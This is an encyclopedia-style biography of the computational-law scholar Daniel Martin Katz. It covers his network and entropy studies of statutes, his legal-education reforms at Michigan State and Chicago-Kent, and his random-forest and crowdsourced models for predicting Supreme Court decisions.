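# Daniel Martin Katz: career and work in computational law

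## Training at Michigan and the study of law as a complex system

Daniel Martin Katz is an American law professor who applies network science, machine learning and language models to law. He teaches at Chicago-Kent College of Law, the law school of the Illinois Institute of Technology, and directs its Law Lab. He works in computational law, which uses data, algorithms and formal models to study law or do legal work. Scholars also call the research side legal informatics or computational legal studies. He co-founded the companies LexPredict and 273 Ventures, and co-wrote the paper reporting that the language model GPT-4 had passed the bar exam.

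Katz earned a bachelor's degree in political science at the University of Oregon in 2000. At the University of Michigan he earned a law degree (J.D.) and a Master of Public Policy, both in 2005, and a doctorate in political science and public policy in 2011. His curriculum vitae lists his dissertation topic as "Modeling the Law as a Complex Adaptive System". One of his advisers was Scott Page, director of Michigan's Center for the Study of Complex Systems. Katz's first listed article, from 2006, was about Chief Justice William Rehnquist and a single case, and by 2008 he was writing about the social structure of the whole judiciary.

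Chicago-Kent College of Law's profile *Daniel Martin Katz* lists two fellowships from Katz's graduate years, one in empirical legal studies at Michigan's law school and one at the Center under IGERT, a National Science Foundation programme that trained doctoral students across disciplines. He held both when *Hustle and Flow* (2010), his study of federal judges with Stafford, appeared. IGERT partly funded his first paper on the United States Code. The law school's John M. Olin Center for Law and Economics supported the research on judges, for which 19 people helped code the data.

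Katz's collaborators Michael Bommarito and Jon Zelner were fellow IGERT trainees. According to IGERT's *Computational legal studies blog created*, the three began their joint research in the programme and published three papers in 2011. Their blog, Computational Legal Studies, was running by spring 2009, when the post *A Social Network Analysis of the American Law Professoriate (Part I)* (2009) explained a draft they had put online the month before. Zelner went on to postdoctoral work at Princeton. Bommarito remained Katz's co-author and later became his business partner.

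### How a statute book becomes a network

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that adjust to one another, so that the whole behaves in ways no single part determines. An ecosystem is an example, but a hurricane is not, according to Ruhl and Katz (2015) in *Measuring, Monitoring, and Managing Legal Complexity*, because it is complex but does not adapt. Law seems to fit the definition because legislators amend statutes, judges interpret them, and the people they govern lobby for changes, all without a central controller. Legal theorists had compared law to these systems for years, mostly in words. Katz and his colleagues wanted to measure the resemblance, mainly with network analysis, which represents things as points joined by links.

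Bommarito and Katz (2010), in *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code*, set out the procedure for the Code, the official compilation of general federal statutes:

1. Take a dated copy of the whole Code and divide it at its own headings. Each title, chapter and section becomes a point.
2. Draw a link from each heading to whatever sits directly beneath it. These links form a tree.
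3. Search each section for references to other sections, and draw an arrow from the citing section to the cited one. The arrows can cut across the tree, as when a tax provision cites the criminal code.
4. Attach to each section the words it contains, then count the points, arrows and words.

Subsections count as part of their section because only a whole section is sure to contain complete sentences. A reference to section 501(c)(3) of the tax title is therefore treated as a reference to section 501.

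Two housing provisions that Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, print as samples show the method on a small scale. Section 4101 of Title 12 limits when an owner of low-income housing may pay off a mortgage early. Section 4105 tells the responsible Secretary to compare a project's rents with 120 percent of the local fair market rent. The sampled passages contain these references:

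| Citing section | Cited section | References |
|---|---|---|
| Title 12, § 4101 | Title 12, § 4114 | 2 |
| Title 12, § 4101 | Title 12, § 1715t | 1 |
| Title 12, § 4105 | Title 12, § 4103 | 1 |
| Title 12, § 4105 | Title 12, § 4104 | 1 |
| Title 12, § 4105 | Title 42, § 1437f | 1 |

The sample has seven points and five arrows, which represent six references because one is repeated. A reader of section 4105 has to consult three other sections, one in a different title. Since section 1437f governs fair market rent, amending it can change the outcome under section 4105 without changing that section's text. The tree puts sections 4101 and 4105 in the same subchapter, but no arrow in the sample joins them, so the tree and the arrows carry different information.

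### Judges and law professors

The method also works on people if the researcher can find something to represent a connection. Katz and Stafford expected many federal judges to ignore a survey about whom they knew and respected, so they used law clerks to connect them. Clerks are lawyers, often new graduates, who assist a judge for a year or two. Katz and Stafford assembled nearly 19,000 "clerk events" (one clerk, one judge, one year) for 1995 to 2004 from staff directories, law firm websites and enquiries to former clerks. They estimated that this was about 95 percent of the total. Most clerks serve only one judge, but in nearly 950 cases a clerk moved on to a second, and Katz and Stafford counted each move as a link between the two judges.

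The links were very unevenly distributed. Of 1,159 lower-court judges, 580 had none and 280 had one. Only 20 had more than ten, and 19 of those sat on the circuit courts, which hear appeals. Douglas Ginsburg ranked first on closeness, which is high when few steps separate a judge from everyone else. Sonia Sotomayor, then an appeals judge, ranked first on betweenness, which counts how often a judge lies on the shortest path between two others. A third ranking, by "authority", is harder to interpret. Katz and Stafford define authority as taking clerks from prominent judges and say that Alex Kozinski and Richard Posner score low on it, but their table ranks them third and eighth.

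They proposed that the skew arose from preferential attachment, a process in which those who already have many links attract more. They called this a working hypothesis because, in a network of this size, they could not distinguish the pattern it predicts from other skewed patterns. Clerks' moves between judges are also an imperfect measure of esteem, since some clerks change judges to live in a different city. The study has no data on rulings, so it did not test the larger claim that well-connected judges steer legal doctrine.

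In *Reproduction of Hierarchy* (2011), Katz, Gubler and colleagues applied the approach to law professors, adapting a method that James Fowler and others had used on political scientists. They collected the faculty lists of 184 American law schools in early 2008, covering more than 7,200 professors, and drew an arrow from the school where each professor had trained to the school that employed them. They left out professors who taught where they had studied. Harvard had placed 993 professors at other schools, followed by Yale with 712 and Michigan with 309. Nine schools had placed none. The political science site Good Authority noted the contrast with its own discipline, where hiring centers on a cluster of departments rather than on two.

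These totals are not adjusted for school size, and Harvard's classes are much larger than Yale's. The team argued that total volume matters when the question is how ideas spread, and tested this with a simulation borrowed from epidemiology. An idea starts at one school and passes, with a fixed probability, to each school that has hired its graduates. Those schools then pass it on in the same way until it stops spreading. The team ran the simulation 500 times per school at each probability, and elite schools had a large advantage. As the probability of transmission rose, the reach of ideas from a school like Harvard grew much faster than that of ideas from a peripheral school.

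The result depends a good deal on two assumptions: that ideas spread only through hiring, and that every graduate carries every idea equally well. Katz and colleagues called the second assumption unrealistic. They also noted that several successful movements in legal thought had begun at places such as Chicago, Wisconsin and Florida State, which leaves open whether Harvard and Yale originate ideas or amplify them.

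### Measuring the Code

Bommarito and Katz had three snapshots of the statutes themselves, from October 2008, November 2009 and March 2010. Over those 17 months, the number of citations between sections rose from 82,208 to 85,921, and the total number of words rose from 22.8 million to 24.2 million. The average section grew from 468 words to 480.

Word counts don't measure variety, so Bommarito and Katz also calculated the Shannon entropy of each section, a standard measure from information theory: H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the share of the section's words that are the word w. A section that repeats one word a hundred times scores 0, and a section of a hundred different words scores about 6.6. The average in 2008 was 5.89, and over the period sections shifted from the 4.5–6 range towards the 6–8 range. They interpreted this as more concepts per section and hence growing "legal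 complexity". Part of the shift may have occurred because longer sections have room for more distinct words. The study period was also short, and the office that compiles the Code works through it title by title and lags behind Congress, so the data could not show which areas of law were growing fastest.

After studying the Code's growth, they ranked its titles by complexity in a 2014 paper, *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*. According to the abstract, which Katz posted on Computational Legal Studies, the framework is based on "knowledge acquisition", an idea from psychology and computer science about what it takes to learn a body of material. It combines structure, language and interdependence into a score for each title. Earlier empirical work had mostly used simple measures such as the number of pages in a bill.

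By then Katz was at Michigan State, and he moved to Chicago-Kent in 2015. In March 2017 he made the argument in *Science* with Bommarito and J.B. Ruhl, a Vanderbilt law professor who had written on law and complexity since the 1990s. According to Illinois Tech's *New Paper in "Science" Describes How to Bring Tools of Complexity Science* (2017), the article treats legal systems as complex adaptive systems and proposes a research agenda of acquiring data, structuring it, building practical applications and learning from them.

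Katz carried out part of that agenda in his 2020 study with the computer scientist Corinna Coupette, the Hamburg-based researcher Dirk Hartung and others. The study covers the federal statutes of the United States and Germany in 25 yearly snapshots.

| Federal statutes | US 1994 | US 2018 | Change | Germany 1994 | Germany 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 14.0 million | 21.2 million | +51% | 4.5 million | 7.4 million | +64% |
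| Structural elements | 452,400 | 828,100 | +83% | 120,600 | 161,400 | +34% |
| Cross-references | 58,000 | 88,600 | +53% | 76,900 | 139,100 | +81% |

The word totals are not directly comparable with those of 2010, because the later team split the text differently and removed notes and annotations. American drafters mainly added headings and subdivisions, while German drafters mainly added references. Katz and colleagues suggest that these methods substitute for each other when a legislature fits new material into old law.

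To find out which areas of law were growing, they needed topics that did not depend on the official headings, since Title 42 of the Code, for instance, covers both social security and space flight. They used an algorithm called Infomap, which simulates a reader following references at random and groups chapters that the reader tends to stay within. They ran it 1,000 times for each country and year, kept the groupings that recurred in 95 percent of runs, and traced them from one year to the next. Some rules moved between groups over time. American provisions on national forests, for example, moved from groups about forestry and mining to one about conservation.

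Social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both countries, and tax also grew strongly. The researchers conclude that the welfare state, backed by the tax state, was the main driver of the law's growth. This conclusion is firmer for Germany than for America, because the 20 largest topic groups, which the researchers labelled themselves, account for about 80 percent of German growth but only about half of American growth. "Driver" here refers only to where the text accumulated. The paper leaves the causal links between legal and social change to future work, and it omits regulations, which government agencies write. A follow-up by the same group with Bommarito, *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021), added regulations for 1998 to 2019 and found them increasingly dominant in the United States, with statutes still dominant in Germany. *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United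 States Legal Code* (2025), by other researchers, cites Katz's papers and extends the American record back to 1926.

In *CompLex*, an overview published in *Europhysics Letters* in 2025, Vivo, Katz and Ruhl (2024) invite physicists into the field. Citation networks are one of several methods it covers. Another treats each Supreme Court justice's vote as a magnetic spin, up or down, and infers from past cases how strongly each pair of justices tends to align. A third estimates how long a reader wandering at random through a statute's headings would take to reach a given provision. Vivo, Katz and Ruhl also look ahead to language models that could read legal texts at scale, but caution that such models can still invent material.

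### Complex, or too complex?

None of these measures shows that a law is too complex, as Katz has said. Ruhl and Katz use the example of the federal tax code, which Americans spent 6.1 billion hours and $168 billion complying with in 2012, and which most of them think is too complex. Showing that the code is complex requires a definition of complexity and a way to measure it, and showing that it is too complex also requires knowing the right amount. Ruhl and Katz argue that compliance costs settle neither question, because they are a consequence of complexity but also depend on other things. Greeks reportedly spend little time on their taxes, for example, but that does not make Greek tax law simple. Ruhl and Katz answer "we don't know" to the question of how complex the legal system should be, and they add that nobody yet knows how complex it is.

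They do suggest where a limit might lie. Complexity helps a system absorb shocks, but it also lets a failure in one part spread to others, and they cite analyses that attribute the 2008 financial crisis partly to tangled regulation. On this view, a legal system would be too complex when its structure put its purposes at risk. To detect that point, they proposed "Legal Maps", live models of the legal network that regulators could stress-test. Even a working map would not fully answer the question, because the right amount of complexity in a tax code depends on how much one values fairness against ease of filing, which can't be determined by counting citations.

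The statute studies have the same gap. Bommarito and Katz warned in 2010 that complexity and difficulty differ, and preferred to call entropy "concept variance". Katz and colleagues argued in 2020 that more headings and references tend to make law harder to navigate, which is plausible, but they did not test it on readers. A cross-reference can also spare the reader a second, slightly different definition of the same term. Showing harm would require measuring, for example, how long people take to find an answer or how many mistakes they make.

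Ruhl and Katz were doubtful even about the obvious remedy of removing cross-references. Provisions are so intertwined, they wrote, that nobody could remove some of the tax code's cross-references and know how the rest of the code would be affected. Until someone could, they recommended building software that guides people through other areas of law as TurboTax does for income tax, while leaving the statutes unchanged.

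## Law teaching from Michigan State to Chicago-Kent, Hamburg and Singapore

Building such software takes people who understand both law and computing, and Katz thought American law schools trained very few of them. He worked out an alternative at Michigan State University, where he taught from 2011 to 2015. In *The MIT School of Law?*, Katz (2014) imagined a hypothetical law school at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He wrote the essay for a symposium in memory of Larry Ribstein, a legal scholar who had warned that law schools could no longer avoid market pressures.

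### The case for a polytechnic law degree

The essay starts from a shortage of legal jobs. American law schools awarded about 46,500 law degrees in 2012–13. Katz took a government forecast of 13,100 new legal jobs a year, added 7,000 to 13,000 for turnover, and got 20,000 to 26,000 openings, about one for every two graduates. He argued that no single school could change that total, but that a school could prepare its students for the growing parts of the market.

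Katz saw most of the growth outside the traditional law firm. In Zahorsky's 2013 profile of him in the American Bar Association's *ABA Journal*, *Tech skills are the key to law students’ future employment*, he gave as examples alternative providers such as Clearspire and Axiom, legal outsourcing companies, and software companies. These employers were short of people who knew the law and could also build software to solve legal problems.

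Katz attributed the shift mainly to corporate clients. After the 2008 financial crisis, many companies told their legal departments to cut spending. The departments began to split cases and deals into parts and send each part to a supplier who could do it well for less. They also grew reluctant to pay for beginners. In a 2011 survey that Katz cites, more than a fifth of 366 legal departments refused to pay for first- or second-year lawyers on at least some matters. Katz thought law firms were slow to adapt because they are partnerships. A partner near retirement who votes to buy new technology gives up income now for returns that will mostly go to others.

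Katz concluded that legal knowledge would remain essential but would no longer set one good firm apart from another, because clients can judge the process that produces legal advice more easily than the quality of the advice itself. He summarized the combination he wanted as "law + tech + design + delivery", where the last three terms stand for process. He thought the clearest opportunity was in electronic discovery, the search of emails and other files for evidence in a lawsuit. Partners who led this work had told him off the record that they would prefer a technically trained graduate to their current staff.

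His model timetable shows what he would add and what he would keep:

| Year | Conventional courses | Technical and business additions |
|---|---|---|
| First | Contracts, torts, property, criminal law, civil procedure, administrative law, legal writing | Electronic discovery; a boot camp on the economics of the profession |
| Second | Corporations, evidence, tax, intellectual property, professional responsibility | Quantitative methods, legal analytics, legal technology, design thinking, finance, accounting; a boot camp on project management and process engineering |
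| Third | Constitutional law, criminal procedure, trusts and estates, clinic | A year-long capstone project |

Third-year students would also take three courses in one specialism, such as tax or cybersecurity. Katz made room by dividing the year into quarters, which allows about a third more courses over three years, and by cutting electives. He would judge each required course, and most electives, by how well it helped students pass the bar exam and find work. In October 2014 he called his proposed changes "quite modest", and the conventional column partly supports that description.

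The intellectual change Katz proposed was larger. He wanted "less Foucault, more Claude Shannon", the engineer whose entropy measure he had applied to the United States Code. Law students would still learn theory, but more of it would come from computer science and applied mathematics. Katz accepted that the humanities suited questions about rights and justice, but thought they had nothing useful to contribute to many other questions.

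He also had a plan for starting such a school, which he summarised as "train, place, and attract", in that order. Professors would first change the teaching, then promote their graduates to employers themselves rather than leaving that to a careers office. Good jobs would attract more applicants. He particularly wanted students from mathematics, engineering and the sciences, whose lower undergraduate grades put them at a disadvantage in law school admissions.

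Katz had better evidence that the old jobs were under pressure than that enough new ones would be created. He reported that the number of legal technology companies on the investment website AngelList had grown from about 15 in 2010 to more than 400 in under four years. But he added that few start-ups attract serious investment, and he did not estimate how many lawyers these companies would hire.

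### The ReInvent Law Laboratory

By the time the essay appeared, Katz had been testing parts of the plan for two years with Renee Newman Knake, a Michigan State colleague who taught legal ethics. According to Zahorsky, in *Best way to boost access to justice?*, they had the idea for the ReInvent Law Laboratory over lunch in summer 2011, and by spring 2012 they had faculty support and outside money for it. The Kauffman Foundation, which promotes entrepreneurship, provided the money. Blackman (2012), in *Congratulations to Reinvent Law at Michigan State*, put the grant at $150,000.

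The laboratory's four themes were law, technology, design and delivery. Its new courses covered electronic discovery, quantitative methods, entrepreneurial lawyering, and ethics and technology. Katz taught the first three alongside ordinary subjects such as criminal procedure. Students could also spend time in London, where they could see how legal businesses worked under looser rules. England and Wales had recently opened their legal market, while American ethics rules generally bar anyone but lawyers from owning or investing in law firms. Knake, who had a particular interest in London, considered the American restriction unconstitutional.

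In February 2013 the laboratory held its first start-up competition. Computational Legal Studies' *ReInvent Law* (2013) reports that fifteen student teams took part and that most had developed their ideas in the laboratory and the entrepreneurial lawyering course. Finalists had six minutes to present a business and could win up to $2,500 to start it, according to MSUToday's *Student entrepreneurs reinvent future of law*.

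Schwartz's *New York Times* article *This Is Law School?* (2014) described a later round. One student proposed a service to help immigrants file their taxes. The $2,000 prize went to Stand'n, an app for finding a lawyer at short notice to cover a routine hearing. Its inventor had not heard of Lawyers on Call, a company that already supplied such lawyers but without an app.

The laboratory also ran free one-day conferences of short talks. The first took place in London in summer 2012, with the legal futurist Richard Susskind as the main speaker, and others followed in Dubai, Palo Alto and New York. Kauffman paid for the American events, and the legal research company LexisNexis helped pay for those in London. Katz was an energetic promoter. Blackman quotes a trade press report in which Katz told an audience at Fordham University that he was developing "a group of assassins" to reform the profession.

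Some colleagues objected to what Katz and Knake were adding to the curriculum. The dean, Joan Howarth, had recruited Katz to bring about change, and she backed him and Knake. She told Schwartz that a more conventional colleague had seen the start-up competition and wondered whether it was a moot court, the mock appeal that law schools have long used for training.

### Results and critics

The laboratory reported its results in its answers for an innovation award, which appear in the College of Law Practice Management's *Michigan State University College of Law* (2013). It said that Katz's technical classes had filled up semester after semester and that more than 500 people had taken free tickets for the Silicon Valley conference. It also said that several first-year students had reported choosing Michigan State because of the programme, and that graduates had found jobs with electronic discovery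 companies and innovative law firms. Zahorsky adds that legal technology companies hired some students straight after they spoke at a conference.

Full classes and free tickets are evidence of interest. The hires are more relevant to whether the teaching helped students find jobs, but the laboratory did not say how many there were, how many of its students had looked for such jobs, or how they fared against classmates who took other courses. Students who sign up for statistics may already have technical backgrounds that employers want. To isolate the effect of the teaching, the laboratory would have needed at least to compare its students with similar students outside the programme.

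That comparison would have helped Katz answer an objection from Robert Condlin, a law professor he quotes in a footnote. Condlin argued that placing students in jobs depends mainly on a school's academic reputation and that a different curriculum would not improve their prospects. Katz disagreed, arguing that schools could still benefit from teaching something better, even if fully "practice-ready" graduates might be impossible.

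Some of Katz's own evidence supports Condlin. He cites consultants who found that, in several firms, some partners from elite law schools rated associates from elite schools above others who matched them on every other measure. Katz took this as a sign that firms rely on pedigree because they lack a better measure, and he expected visible technical skill to provide one. Brian Tamanaha, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thought such programmes might matter most for schools outside the top tier, but told Schwartz it "remains to be seen" whether employers would choose a Michigan State graduate over one from the University of Michigan.

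Paul Campos, of the University of Colorado, called the Michigan State approach admirable but ironic, since the new technologies were destroying traditional legal jobs. He said the basic problem was that schools were producing far too many law graduates. Katz agreed that there might be fewer lawyers in future, but told Zahorsky that a graduate only had to do better than the competition, just as someone chased by a bear only has to outrun the other people.

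That is a good reason for one school to act early, but it does little for law graduates as a whole. Katz acknowledged this in another footnote, writing that the benefit was especially strong while very few schools were pursuing the strategy. The one way he proposed to enlarge the market was to make legal services affordable for the many people who go without them. The laboratory encouraged students to work on this, but its reported results do not show how many people got legal help.

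Michael Simkovic and Frank McIntyre questioned whether the crisis would last. Their study of the value of a law degree suggested that the downturn was within the range of past cycles. Katz thought the change was structural, and asked why clients who had learned to pay less would go back to paying more. He also argued that his proposal did not depend on the answer, because a school can always teach better. That is fair, but the urgency of his case, and students' willingness to give up electives for it, depended a good deal on old jobs not returning. He also had a personal stake in the forecast because he had invested his own money in legal technology companies.

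After Katz left in 2015, the programme continued under other names. That July, Michigan State opened the Center for Legal Services Innovation, or LegalRnD, under Daniel Linna, a law school classmate of Katz's who had taught alongside him. Rynkiewicz's *Dan Linna* describes it as ReInvent Law refocused on the delivery of legal services and access to them. It still offered classes in quantitative analysis, legal analytics and entrepreneurial lawyering, according to MSUToday's *New center aims to improve practice of law through science* (2015). Michigan State's current Center for Law, Technology & Innovation later replaced LegalRnD. Other law schools were also teaching innovation by then, and Linna built an index of such teaching at 40 schools.

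### Chicago-Kent and the Law Lab

Katz joined Chicago-Kent as an associate professor in autumn 2015 and became a full professor in 2018. Ronald Staudt, who ran the school's Center for Access to Justice & Technology, had invited him. In Illinois Tech Magazine's *Rebel With a Cause*, Katz said that his work at Michigan State had responded to critics of legal education. People at Illinois Tech, by contrast, were already doing what he advocated, he said, and he wanted to speed it up.

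He founded the Law Lab there as a centre for teaching and research on legal innovation, with plans for students to practise design methods and build tools for legal decisions. He carried over much of the model timetable into his own courses. He taught electronic discovery in 2015, legal analytics from 2016 and legal process improvement from 2017, along with civil procedure and professional responsibility. In spring 2018 he added a course on blockchain, cryptocurrency and law with Nelson Rosario, a former student of the school.

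Chicago-Kent also offers a certificate in legal innovation and technology, which students earn as part of the ordinary law degree (J.D.), and a master's degree (LL.M.) in the same field. According to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *J.D. Certificate in Legal Innovation and Technology*, Katz directs the certificate through the Law Lab, and students hear from professionals who use the skills in their jobs. The school was still offering the certificate in August 2026. It goes less far than Katz's 2014 proposal that every student take quantitative methods and legal analytics.

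By 2021 he was giving a broader reason for the training. In Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Law Lab Leader Co-Edits New Book on Integration of Law and Technology*, he said that people often encounter the law through an information system. A lawyer who doesn't understand these systems will therefore struggle to understand how the law works in practice, even outside the technology business.

### Stanford, Hamburg and Singapore

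Singapore Management University's *Faculty Profile* showed Katz with four academic affiliations in July 2026:

| Institution | Position | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago-Kent College of Law | Professor of Law | Since 2018 |
| CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics | Affiliate | Since 2014 |
| Bucerius Law School, Hamburg | Academic Director, Center for Legal Technology and Data Science | Since 2020 |
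| Singapore Management University | Yong Pung How Visiting Professor of Law | 2025–2028 |

Katz's loosest affiliation is with Stanford, where he is an outside member of CodeX and has spoken regularly at its conferences and lecture series.

Katz has visited Bucerius Law School in Hamburg regularly since 2016, according to the school's page *Prof. Dr. Daniel Katz*. He became academic director of its summer programme in legal technology and operations in 2018 and took on the centre two years later. He has also taught legal analytics and artificial intelligence there. Between 2018 and 2021 he also taught at the University of Toronto and at IE Law in Madrid.

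He first went to Singapore in May 2022 as Jones Day Visiting Professor, a visit he said had taken more than two years to happen (Katz, 2022, *Daniel Katz*). Singapore Management University now lists him among its full-time faculty, although he has kept his chair in Chicago. His teaching interests there include the governance of AI, and one of his research areas is "Legal Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence".

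His 2014 essay advised schools to steer students towards tasks that software could not do, teach them to use software for the rest and, where possible, prepare them to build it. He wrote that legal technology could not yet provide personal advice or high-level strategy, and might never do so. The usefulness of his advice depends on how accurately a school predicts what software will be able to do when its students graduate, and Katz warned against fitting a curriculum too closely to current jobs.

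### Honours

Most of the early honours date from 2013 and concern the Michigan State work. The *ABA Journal* named Katz and Knake among that year's ten Legal Rebels, its list of people changing the profession. Katz also appeared in the Fastcase 50, the legal research company's list of innovators and leaders in law. The laboratory won an InnovAction Award from the College of Law Practice Management for innovation in legal services, as MSUToday's *College of Law earns international innovation award* (2013) reported.

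The same College made Katz a fellow in October 2017. Its fellows nominate candidates for their work in managing legal practice, and its trustees elect them, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Professor Daniel Martin Katz named a fellow of the College of Law*.

In 2025 the *Financial Times* and the research company RSGI listed 20 leading "legal market shapers" from the previous two decades, and included Katz for his work in legal AI and entrepreneurship. The list appeared in a retrospective on innovation in the legal sector, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Financial Times Recognizes Chicago-Kent Law Professor as a Top 20 Legal Market*.

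These awards are good evidence of Katz's standing among people who want to change legal practice, but weaker evidence about his teaching, because the judges were rewarding innovation and some had links to the work. The *ABA Journal*, for example, co-sponsored the laboratory's New York conference a few months after naming its founders Legal Rebels.

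## Predicting court decisions and the company LexPredict

Katz wanted law students to learn statistics because he thought that much of what lawyers sell is prediction. *Quantitative Legal Prediction* (Katz, 2013) lists questions that clients ask: whether they have a case, how much they could lose, what the work will cost, and what would happen if they left a provision out of a contract. Lawyers mostly answer from experience. Quantitative legal prediction is Katz's term for answering with data from many similar matters.

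An experienced lawyer may have seen thousands of disputes, but not hundreds of thousands, and those disputes may not be typical. People also make well-documented errors of judgment, such as overrating whatever comes easily to mind. Katz expected people and machines together to do better than either alone, though he did not think software would remove every error. In California Lawyer's *Using data for strategy*, he said that human judgment was still central to how lawyers answered the question "Do I have a case?", but that data was beginning to supplement or replace some of it.

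### Legal tasks as forecasts

Katz's examples from 2013 cover a wide range of legal work:

| Task | What the user wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buying legal services | What other clients really pay for similar lawyers | TyMetrix, which pooled clients' bills covering more than $42 billion of spending |
| Hiring | Which junior lawyers will do well | Lawyer Metrics, which compared traits on résumés with performance at work |
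| Patent litigation | Who is likely to win | LexMachina, which had data on more than 130,000 cases |
| Electronic discovery | Which documents are relevant to a lawsuit | Predictive coding, which several companies offered |

In predictive coding, an expert first labels a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant. A program finds the words, authors and dates that tend to go with each label, then uses them to sort the remaining documents. Katz expected large savings because document review made up more than 70 percent of the cost of electronic discovery and was still mostly done by people.

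He also described a model, built by Blakeley McShane and others, that used only facts known on the day of filing to predict whether a securities fraud class action would settle and for how much. McShane's team fitted the model to 899 cases and tested it on 299 others. They then ran a harder test, holding back the 286 cases from the last two years of their data, and the results remained strong. Both tests were out-of-sample, meaning that the model had not seen the outcomes it was predicting. Katz thought lawyers should demand such tests before relying on any model.

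He expected the total number of legal jobs to fall. In a made-up example, 100 lawyers handle 1,000 units of work, and machines become able to do 300 of those units with help. Seventy traditional jobs remain, along with 15 new ones for people who know both law and technology.

Katz was more cautious about how accurate the forecasts could be. He thought that law, as a complex adaptive system, was more like the weather than the tides. Both are complex, but tide tables are reliable months ahead, while weather forecasts are little use beyond a week or two. The best available legal forecast might therefore resemble a farmer's almanac, which is often wrong about a particular day but still gives its owner an advantage over someone without one.

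### The Supreme Court model

Katz acknowledged that clients care less about the Supreme Court's roughly 80 cases a year than about when an ordinary lawsuit will settle and for how much. The Court's decisions are still good for testing prediction methods, because the justices' votes are public and scholars have coded them as far back as 1791.

Theodore Ruger, Andrew Martin and two colleagues ran a well-known contest in predicting U.S. Supreme Court decisions in 2002. Their statistical model correctly predicted 75 percent of the term's 78 cases, against 59 percent for a group of legal experts. The experts did slightly better on individual justices' votes, predicting 67.9 percent correctly against the model's 66.7 percent. But the model applied only to the nine justices who had served together since 1994, so it couldn't be used once one of them left.

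Katz and Michael Bommarito, his collaborator since Michigan, set out to build a model for any term and any group of justices. They worked with Josh Blackman, a law professor in Houston. An early version, which Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2014), in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, described, covered 1953 to 2013 and got 69.7 percent of cases right. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, replaced it with a model that went back to 1816. It works as follows:

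1. Take every justice's vote in every case from the Supreme Court Database, in which experts have coded up to 240 variables per case. Classify each vote as "reverse", "affirm" or "other", depending on what it would do to the lower court's decision.
2. Describe each vote with features, such as the justice, the parties, the legal issue and the court the case came from. Convert categories into yes-or-no columns, so that the 13 possible reasons for hearing a case become 13 columns.
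3. Add features calculated from past behavior. These include how often the justice has voted to reverse, how often the justice dissents, and how far the justice's usual left-right position is from the lower court's decision. By 2015 there were 1,501 columns.
4. Before each term, train the model on earlier terms only. It predicts a January case without using any decisions announced since October.
5. Predict each justice's vote. If most of the predicted votes are to reverse, predict that the Court will reverse.

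One feature is the time between oral argument and decision, which helps prediction because quick decisions tend to be unanimous. Nobody knows this number at the time of the argument, but Katz and colleagues answer that a forecaster can update it as the days pass. Their historical scores are therefore best understood as scores for forecasts made just before each decision. Someone forecasting a pending case would also have to code its legal issue and other variables before the Court ruled.

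The predictions come from a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. For example, the first question might be whether a justice reverses more often than the rest of the Court, and the next whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. The contest model of 2002 used single trees, which are easy to read but can change greatly after a small change in the data. A single tree can also fit chance patterns in past cases that won't recur, a problem called overfitting.

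A random forest reduces this problem by growing each tree from a random sample of past votes and a random selection of features, so that the trees differ. If three trees are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will be right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8 percent of the time, so a majority vote is more accurate than any one tree. The gain is smaller in practice because real trees learn from the same history and share some mistakes.

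Katz and colleagues started with 125 trees, trained on the terms from 1791 to 1816, and added five each term. When a justice joined or left the Court, they grew a new forest.

### How much better than guessing?

Katz and colleagues tested the model on 28,009 cases and 243,882 votes from 1816 to 2015. They report that it correctly predicted 70.2 percent of the cases and 71.9 percent of the votes, although their breakdown of the votes implies a figure closer to 70 percent.

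These scores mean little without a null model, a simple rule that a real model must beat. The Court affirmed in 16,718 of the 28,009 cases, counting anything short of a majority to reverse as an affirmance, so always guessing "affirm" would have been right 59.7 percent of the time. That rule works badly for the modern Court, which reversed in 63 percent of cases over the last 35 terms studied. Always guessing "reverse", the usual advice among lawyers, would have failed for most of the Court's earlier history.

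Katz and colleagues therefore used a stricter null model, which predicts whichever outcome was most common over the previous ten terms. They chose ten terms because that gave close to the best results over the whole period, so the model had an advantage no real forecaster would have had.

| Method, 1816–2015 | Cases correct | Votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "affirm" | 59.7% | – |
| Most common outcome of the last ten terms | 67.5% | 66.2% |
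| Random forest | 70.2% | 71.9% |

In predicting case outcomes, the model beat always guessing "affirm" by 10.5 percentage points. Most of that gain came from following the Court's recent tendency, since the ten-term rule alone gained 7.8 points. The remaining 2.7 points amount to about 750 cases over two centuries, or fewer than four a term. The difference is statistically significant, and it was larger over the past century, when the model beat the ten-term rule by nearly 5 percent.

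The model's advantage also varied over time. It did poorly against the ten-term rule in its early decades, when it had little history to learn from, and began to beat the rule consistently in the late nineteenth century. Under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005, its performance dipped relative to both the ten-term rule and always guessing "reverse". Katz and colleagues could not tell whether the Court had changed in some lasting way, though they thought it had become less predictable.

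### FantasySCOTUS

Blackman had meanwhile been collecting predictions from people through FantasySCOTUS, a free online game he launched in 2009. It is modelled on fantasy sports leagues, and players score points for correctly guessing each justice's vote. First prize has ranged from a "golden gavel" trophy to $10,000. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) covers six terms of the game, from 2011 to 2016, with 7,284 participants and 425 cases. Most players did not stay long, and only six took part in every term.

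There are many ways to turn such a crowd into one prediction. A researcher can count everyone equally, include only players who have predicted a minimum number of cases, follow the players with the best records, or give better players more weight. Katz and colleagues tried 277,201 combinations of these choices. For each case, they used only information available before the decision. They gave four examples alongside the rule of always guessing "reverse":

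| Method, 2011–2016 terms | Cases correct |
|---|---|
| Always guess "reverse" | 64.6% |
| Simple majority of all players | 66.4% |
| Follow the most accurate player | 65.7% |
| Follow the most accurate player with at least five cases | 72.8% |
| Best of the 277,201 combinations | 80.8% |

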